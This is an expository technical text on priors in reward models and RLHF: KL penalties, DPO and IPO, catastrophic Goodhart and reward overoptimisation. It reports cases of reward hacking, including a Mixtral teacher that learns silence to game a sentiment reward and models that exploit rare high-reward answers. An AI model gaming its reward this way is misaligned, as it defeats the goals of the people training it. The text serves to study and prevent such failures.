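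A penalty may preserve such a difference. Two published reward models, one from each family, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a regulariser that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think it may also preserve the base model's values, but they did not test its effect separately. Their evidence comes mainly from single-word answers, which are easy to search exhaustively but unlike most answers that people compare.

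### Goals and mistakes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose the better answer more often than the worse one. If they did the opposite, reversing the sign of every score would predict exactly the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, develop this into a general argument about inferring goals from behaviour:

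1. Behaviour depends on two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The planner is the procedure that turns goals into actions, including all of a person's biases. An observer sees only the actions.
2. Every reward function fits the observed behaviour when combined with some planner, since one possible planner ignores the goals and always produces that behaviour. Watching the person in every possible situation would therefore not exclude any goal.
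3. Preferring simple explanations does not exclude absurd ones. The complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits can generate the behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But an absurd pair can be almost that simple. One has no goals and a planner that just repeats the behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and has a planner that maximises it.
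4. Nor does simplicity distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing both the reward function and the planner's use of it gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program.
5. The pair that people would recognise as correct is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Irrelevant numbers, for example, influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

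A simplicity prior therefore favours the absurd pairs. If each extra bit of program halves the prior probability, a correct pair that needs 100 more bits than an absurd one starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable. Observations cannot change this ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

The second and fourth steps are hard to dispute. The third requires a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language that gives the correct pair a very short program. The fifth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of questions. The argument concerns program length, but an L2 penalty has the same problem with reversed scores, because changing the sign of every weight in a linear reward model leaves the sum of squares unchanged.

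The available replies add assumptions about human error. One approach, like the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people choose better actions more often but make random mistakes. It fails when mistakes are systematic, because repeated errors look like preferences. Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the person's goals. Another proposal treats apparent biases as good uses of limited time and computation. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely hard to apply and assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for. They also point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

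Suppose labellers choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the long answer's reward is then higher by ln 4, or 1.39. Suppose also that when both answers are correct and differ in length by the same amount, labellers choose the longer one 90% of the time, which implies a difference of 2.20. If the effect of length is a mistake, subtracting it puts the short correct answer ahead by 0.81. If people value length, the subtraction is wrong. The choices are the same in both cases, so the engineers have to decide whether favouring long answers is a mistake.

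### Explicit priors in neural reward models

Several teams have recently given reward models explicit priors, often to measure uncertainty. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) finds the MAP estimate for a final layer of about 512 weights on a frozen language model. It then uses the Laplace approximation (unrelated to a Laplace prior), which approximates the posterior by a Gaussian with the same peak and curvature. The method uses the resulting uncertainty to choose which pairs people should compare next.

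For a single difference d with a standard Gaussian prior, the curvature after n choices is 1 + nP(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance of A. After 100 evenly split choices, the curvature is 26 and the standard deviation is 0.20. After 100 unanimous choices, the curvature is only about 4.2 and the standard deviation is 0.49, because unanimous choices constrain the size of the difference less. *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor P(1 − P) to save computation, which would give a standard deviation of 0.10 in both cases.

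*RewardUQ* compared such a Bayesian final layer with two kinds of ensemble and a method based on dropout, using base models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights and training sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones. The Bayesian layer scored best in most settings but fell behind an ensemble on one data set, and no method was consistently best. The size of the base model and its earlier training mattered most. The better starting models had already learned from about 26 million comparisons, roughly 100 times as many as the largest training set in the study, so much of their advantage probably came from this extra data.

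A sparse prior produced larger gains in the experiments of Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their model describes each answer by a list of non-negative factors and multiplies these by non-negative weights shared across all answers. Both have Gamma priors, which allow only positive values and can concentrate near zero. With a shape parameter of 1, a Gamma prior is the positive half of a Laplace prior. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons that each reward model ranked correctly:

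| Base model | Training comparisons | Standard Bradley–Terry training | With sparse priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 68.8 | 74.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 72.1 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | 76.6 | 78.8 |

The new method added 5.4 points for the older base model with 40,000 comparisons. This was about as much as switching to the newer base model added (5.7 points), and more than ten times as much data added without the method (3.3 points). The benefit was much smaller for a strong reward model with 8 billion weights, whose score on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 93.1 to 93.6. That gain also includes the effect of another round of training.

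The prior may not account for all of the improvement, because the new method also changes the architecture, forces scores to be non-negative and adds randomness to the factors. Duan and colleagues report that the method still beat the strong baseline on every data set at extreme settings of the coefficient that controls the prior's strength, which suggests that the other changes contribute. The gain also barely shrank with ten times as much data. A prior on the shared weights should have less influence as data accumulate, although a prior on each answer's factors need not, because it applies anew to every answer.

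The method did help when data were scarce. On RewardBench, a model trained with it on 1,000 comparisons matched a standard model trained on 20,000. The model also relied less on length. In a test set designed so that the worse answers were longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12, although training did not explicitly target length.

Engineers can also collect ratings of separate qualities. These can distinguish between explanations that fit the comparisons equally well, whereas a penalty can only favour one of them. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one model on both comparisons and ratings. With both, a model with 7 billion weights outperformed a baseline with 70 billion.

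### Labellers who disagree

All these models give each answer a single underlying quality and treat disagreement as noise or uncertainty about it. This works if labellers disagree because of random mistakes. Suppose 90% of choices favour A, and 40% of the labels are then reversed at random. A still wins 58% of the time, so it still ranks higher. But if half the labellers firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the estimated difference in quality approaches zero as the data grow, and the model treats two opposed groups like one indifferent group.

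With three answers, giving each a single score can misrepresent labellers' preferences under any prior. Suppose one third of the labellers rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. To match this, the Bradley–Terry model would need r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A all to equal ln 2, but these differences always sum to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison. No prior over the scores can improve on that fit on average, because no set of scores produces the observed pattern.

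Some reward models predict a mean and a variance for each answer, usually with Gaussian noise. These models still cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A more than half the time, because an answer can do that only if it has the higher mean. Recording how strongly people prefer an answer doesn't solve this either, though it preserves useful information. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that standard training turns preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 into the same label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they correspond to reward differences of 0.04 and 4.6.

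Giving each group its own scores solves the problem if the engineers know who made each choice. Suppose ten labellers all choose A and ten others all choose B. A single score difference fitted to all twenty is zero under either prior from the earlier table. Separate differences for the two groups, with standard Gaussian priors, are 1.63 and −1.63, and the model predicts each group's next choice with 84% confidence. A prior can then help by pulling each person's scores towards a common average until that person has made enough choices to justify a departure. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that adapts in a related way, by inferring a posterior over the reward from a few examples supplied at the time of use.

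## The reference model as a prior in training on human feedback

A reward model only scores answers, so engineers usually use reinforcement learning to change what a language model writes. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step shapes preference in the third sense, what a trained model tends to do. The standard recipe includes a KL penalty, which penalises the language model for answering differently from the reference model, the model this training starts from. The penalty applies to outputs instead of weights and has a more exact Bayesian interpretation than weight decay.

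### A posterior over answers

Consider a single prompt. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to answer y, π(y) for the trained model's probability and r(y) for the reward. Training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀), with KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where both sums run over all possible answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible π is a Bayesian posterior. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), dividing by β lets the reward move inside the logarithm:

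J(π)/β = Σ π(y) ln[π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]

The numerators do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π)/β = ln Z − KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The maximum is therefore at π = π*. The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood.

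Suppose there are three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.003 |
| B | 1 | 0.399 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| C | 3 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

At β = 1, answer C becomes about twelve times more likely, but its probability under the reference model was so low that the trained model still seldom gives it. At β = 0.25, the reward outweighs the prior. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.14 nats at β = 1 and 5.8 nats at β = 0.25.

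Without the penalty, the best model gives answer C every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite signs of it in translation, summarisation and dialogue, such as repetitive and less fluent text. They argue that collapse would be a fault even with a perfect reward, because a language model should be able to write more than one thing.

An answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, because any other value would make the KL divergence infinite. But a language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so real reference models give answers very small probabilities instead of zero, and a large enough reward can raise them. Engineers can also exclude answers through the reward. If every answer with a swear word gets a reward of minus infinity, the optimal model never swears, and the other answers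 keep their relative probabilities.

### How this prior differs from a prior on weights

The reference model describes which answers are plausible for each prompt, unlike a Gaussian prior on the weights, which describes which networks are plausible. Changing the weights therefore does not increase the penalty if the outputs stay the same. The penalty is computed only on the prompts used in training, so it constrains answers to other prompts only as far as the network generalises.

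Training with an L2 penalty aims for the peak of a posterior over weights. Training with a KL penalty also produces a single network, but at the optimum that network's outputs follow the whole posterior over answers. At β = 1, answer B is the most probable under this posterior, but the optimal model still gives answer A about a third of the time. Because a real network may be unable to represent π* exactly, Korbak and colleagues describe the training as variational inference, which looks for the closest approximation to a posterior within a limited family of distributions.

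One can also sample from π* without training, by drawing answers from the reference model and accepting each with probability exp((r − 3)/β), where 3 is the highest reward. At β = 1, this accepts 5% of the A answers, 14% of the B answers and all of the C answers, or about one draw in 12 overall. At β = 0.25, it accepts only one draw in 880.

The analogy with Bayes' rule is weakest for the evidence. A likelihood is the probability of observed data, whereas exp(r/β) depends on a reward and a temperature that engineers chose. Since exp(r/0.25) is exp(r) to the fourth power, setting β to 0.25 counts the same reward as evidence four times. If engineers train at β = 1, then use the result as the reference model for a second run with the same reward and β, the optimum is the same as for a single run at β = 0.5 with the original reference model. Updating a belief twice on the same evidence is normally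 a mistake, but here it is equivalent to halving β. This prior also does not weaken as engineers train on more prompts, because β stays fixed.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on such settings and does not yet explain an earlier finding that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for π* does produce that pattern if the rewards of the reference model's answers are Gaussian. If their standard deviation is s, the optimum raises the average reward by s²/β at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s times the square root of twice the divergence. This explanation is only partial, because a model halfway through training need not be optimal for any β.

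### The matching penalty on weights

For small changes, the KL penalty is also approximately a penalty on weights. If Δ is the vector of changes from the reference model's weights,

KL(π‖π₀) ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly each weight, and each pair of weights, affects the log-probabilities of the reference model's answers. The KL penalty then resembles a Gaussian prior centred on the reference weights. This prior is narrow in directions that change the answers and wide in directions that do not.

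Suppose a model has a single weight w and answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Moving w from 0 to 0.4 raises that probability from 50% to 60%, which is a KL divergence of 0.02. Moving w from 5 to 5.4 raises it from 99.3% to 99.6%, which is a KL divergence of 0.0004. An L2 penalty on the distance from the reference weights would be the same for both moves.

Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for preserving a network's old skills, penalises weight changes in proportion to the Fisher information. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) note that it can be seen as approximate KL minimisation. In their tests on a small image classifier, a Fisher-weighted distance between the old and new weights accounted for 58% of the variation in how much the network forgot, while the KL divergence accounted for 96%. This comparison does not isolate the approximation's error, because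 they measured the Fisher information on the old task and the KL divergence on the new one.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes their method, DPO, as the KL result read in reverse. If a model is optimal for some reward, its probabilities reveal that reward:

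r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

In the table above, the optimum at β = 1 gives ln(0.636/0.399) = 0.47 for answer B and ln(0.352/0.6) = −0.53 for answer A. The difference is 1, as it should be. The unknown Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels from such differences, which are all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. DPO therefore treats

β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B))

as the difference in reward between two answers, and trains π to make people's choices probable. The reference model enters as a handicap. If it strongly favours the answer that people rejected, the trained model has to overcome those odds before it ranks the chosen answer higher.

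When a finite best-fitting reward exists, DPO and reinforcement learning with that reward have the same optimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves this even for choices that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. But the DPO loss contains no KL term, and it constrains only the answers that people compared. If they compare only A and B, the probabilities (0.35, 0.64, 0.01) and (0.0036, 0.0064, 0.99) for A, B and a third answer C have the same loss, because the ratio of A to B is the same. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.14 and 6.8 nats. Reinforcement learning would penalise the full 6.8 nats.

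DPO also needs comparisons. Other methods can use any reward, including an automatic check of whether an answer is correct (see the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

### When preferences look certain

Without a prior on the rewards, unanimous choices again make the best-fitting reward difference infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal model then gives the losing answer zero probability at every β. The KL penalty therefore fails to keep the model close to the reference model when the data look most decisive.

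Small samples of judgements are often unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three judges will all choose A about half the time, and a pair with only one judge will always look unanimous.

A separate reward model offers some protection, because in practice it does not fit such data perfectly. Suppose that the reference model gives two answers equal probability and that ten people all prefer the first. The standard Gaussian prior on the difference in reward limits it to 1.63, as in the earlier example, and the KL penalty then has a finite reward to work against. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose another remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the reward with the probability that people prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative, which can never exceed 1. The table shows how often each optimal model gives the preferred answer:

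| β | DPO | Reward model with Gaussian prior, then KL penalty | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 54% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | over 99.99% | 99% |

In the middle column, the prior on rewards keeps the prior on answers effective. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with three possible answers, in which the first beat the other two and the second beat the third. DPO ended with the first answer at probability 1 for every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large. They did not test a language model, where the failure may be less complete because many prompts share the same weights and engineers can stop training early.

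*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities without keeping either probability near its reference value. Like DPO, IPO cannot distinguish between a model that gives an uncompared answer a probability of 0.01 and one that gives it 0.99. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example in their appendix, and their proof of a unique optimum assumes that the compared answers cover everything the reference model can produce.

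### The price of a rare answer

An explicit KL penalty covers every answer, but it can be surprisingly cheap to overcome. Suppose the reference model does something with probability p, such as praising the user instead of answering. The cheapest way to make this certain is to drop all other answers and multiply the probabilities of the rest by 1/p. The KL divergence is then

ln(1/p)

This is 4.6 nats for a behaviour that occurs once in 100 answers, 13.8 for one in a million and 27.6 for one in a trillion. At β = 0.1, an extra reward of 1.38 is enough to make the optimal model show a one-in-a-million behaviour half the time. Making the reference model ten times less likely to show the behaviour raises the figure by only 2.3 nats.

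Occasional use adds even less to the KL divergence. Raising the probability of the same behaviour from one in a million to one in 100 adds about 0.08 nats. If a few such answers have enormous rewards, the average reward can rise a lot while the model stays very close to its reference.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this happens. They write the reward as true utility plus an error. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−kt) for every positive k. The table takes a reward with a heavy tail and one with an exponential tail, and shows the KL cost of raising the probability of a reward above t to 10/t. Each change raises the average reward by at least about 10:

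| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost if the reference probability is t⁻³ | KL cost if it is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If the true utility is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change its average. The model then gets a huge reward for answers that are no more useful than before. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

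The Bayesian formula also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the total Z is then infinite for every β and there is no posterior for training to approximate. If answer length is limited, there are finitely many possible answers and Z is finite, but a few answers with extreme rewards may account for nearly all of it.

The theorem shows that bad models exist at low KL divergence, but it does not show that training finds them. Results can also be much better when the tails are light. For example, if utility and error are independent Gaussians with variances 1 and 3, the optimum raises average utility by 1/β and average error by 3/β. Three-quarters of the apparent gain is error, but utility keeps rising as β falls.

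Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. The rewards looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny part of the possible sequences, but on this evidence the KL penalty was not failing through heavy tails.

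Optimising for a reward model can fail even when the model's errors are light-tailed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising a small reward model too far reduces true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because errors and utility are not independent. In one of their examples, errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but occur only on mediocre answers. The highest rewards then go to mediocre answers with large errors, so selecting for reward brings utility back to its starting average. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked.

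### Reference models that are themselves predictions

A reference model is usually a network trained to predict what people write, so a trained model can stay close to it and still differ from people. Suppose people never do something, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it cannot rule it out. If the trained model copies the reference model exactly, the KL divergence between the two models is zero, but the trained model's KL divergence from people is infinite.

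In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this gap widens in unfamiliar situations. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable predictor and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is its program length in bits. In their proof, they take a predictor that fits the data and modify it so that it behaves as before until some event that has never happened, then pursues high reward. If this adds Δ bits to the program, the modified predictor has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Past data cannot change that ratio, since both predictors have made identical predictions so far.

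After the event, the imitator must therefore assign the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), so the penalty for switching to it is at most about 0.69Δ nats. For Δ = 100, this bound is 69 nats, however long the behaviour lasts and however certain it is that the people would never behave that way. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the penalty more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

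No real system performs this kind of inference, so they looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. They trained a copy of it to play a teacher in a written conversation, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The original Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference model. A constant penalty per token proved hard to tune, so they gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

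With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the sentiment model scored the empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicts more silence once a transcript contains several silences. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat version in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat version in 85%.

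A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of a teacher repeatedly answering with silence. If they are right, the trained model is further from human behaviour than from its reference model. The experiment supports the claim that training can exploit simple behaviours which a predictor fails to rule out, but it does not show that high-reward behaviour is generally simple, which the argument about advanced systems also depends on. The sentiment reward was crude, and a better one would not have rewarded silence.

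Silent turns were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones when the total KL budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to watch the total KL divergence of an episode instead of the average per token.

### Other penalties and other priors

The KL penalty is weak against rare answers because its cost grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. A chi-squared penalty uses the ratio of probabilities itself:

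χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

Making an event of probability p certain now costs 1/p − 1, which is 999,999 for a one-in-a-million behaviour. With a penalty of (β/2)χ², the optimum is

π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − c)/β)

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Probability now rises in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, answers A, B and C get 0, 0.99 and 0.01. Under the KL penalty, C got 0.88. The change also closes the loophole in the heavy-tailed example: raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from 10⁻⁹ to 0.01 costs 0.15 nats of KL divergence but has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

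*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) builds this idea into a DPO-style method, and *Reinforcement Learning* describes the result as provably robust to overoptimisation, unlike standard DPO. The penalty still cannot correct errors in the reward for common answers, and it discourages rare good answers as strongly as rare bad ones. In the example, C might really have been the best answer.

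Total variation distance can be a worse measure than KL divergence, though it looks stricter. It is the total amount of probability that moves from some answers to others. A limit of 0.2 would let training move 0.2 from answer A to answer C, even if C had started at zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only actions that maximise reward become more likely, even if the reference model imitates people perfectly.

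Cohen and colleagues propose changing the prior. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible predictor assigns to it. If three plausible predictors give an action 0.01, 0.001 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system requests help from a person. If the true description of the people being imitated is among the plausible predictors, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as tight as the same limit relative to the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse an ensemble of networks as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

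Engineers can also improve the reference model itself. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, reports that using human feedback from the start of pretraining tends to work better than using it only in fine-tuning. Pretraining with feedback directly lowers the probability that the reference model assigns to unwanted text. Each tenfold reduction adds only 2.3 nats to the penalty for producing that text, however, so this approach cannot replace a sound reward.

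### Training without the penalty

Some recent reinforcement learning omits the KL penalty, for example on maths problems whose answers a program can check. The penalty helps guard against errors in the reward, and automatic checking reduces those errors. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion weights without the penalty on maths, science questions and tool use, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a fixed set of correct answers. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning scored almost as well as before on unrelated tests, while the fine-tuned models' scores fell much more. The reinforcement learning models also stayed closer to the starting model in KL divergence.

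Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just generated. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two correct ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Discarding the wrong answer leaves the correct ones with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from the original model is then 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the rarer correct answer would also give perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of 2.3 nats.

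The probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 are the reference model's posterior given that the answer is correct, and π* approaches this posterior as β tends to zero. The starting model can therefore act as a prior without any penalty, much as gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm fit in linear regression. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on a success-or-failure reward converges to the closest fully successful model.

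The theorem assumes idealised updates. If the model has one adjustable score for each answer, plain gradient ascent on the success rate strengthens the more common correct answer faster. Suppose a wrong answer starts with probability 0.6 and two correct answers start with 0.3 and 0.1. When accuracy reaches 99%, the probabilities are about 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04. The divergence from the starting distribution is 1.02 nats, not far above the minimum of 0.86 for that accuracy, but the rarer correct answer has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.04.

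Researchers agree more about the effect than about its cause. Shenfeld and colleagues report that Lai and colleagues (2025) credited learning from wrong answers, which reinforcement learning makes less likely and supervised fine-tuning ignores. To test this, Shenfeld's team compared four methods on the science questions. Learning only from the model's own correct answers kept it about as close to its starting point as learning from its wrong answers too. Learning from other models' wrong answers moved it about as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to on-policy data rather than to other choices such as a KL penalty. It adds that the data need only be approximately on-policy. Fine-tuning on answers regenerated at every pass through the data was enough, but fine-tuning only on the initial model's answers was not.

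The source of the data may matter only because of the distribution it leads to. In a small image task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest perfectly accurate solution directly, and supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats their account as complementary to one based on the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence of the target from the model, which forces the model to cover everything in the data, whereas reinforcement learning minimises the divergence of the model from the target.

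Korbak and colleagues had argued that reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL term. The two results are compatible because they concern different rewards. When many answers are equally correct, they all earn the same reward, so the starting model's tendencies can determine which one the trained model gives. But if rewards are graded, as a reward model's are, the optimum of unpenalised training is still to always give the highest-scoring answer. In the three-answer example, that means always giving answer C, which is 6.9 nats from the reference model.

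Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting in moderately sized language models. They did not test whether on-policy training protects against errors in the reward, but it gives some protection because it can reinforce only answers the model samples. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per answer has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 sampled answers. If it appears and earns a higher reward than honest answers, though, no term in the objective limits how often the model then uses it.
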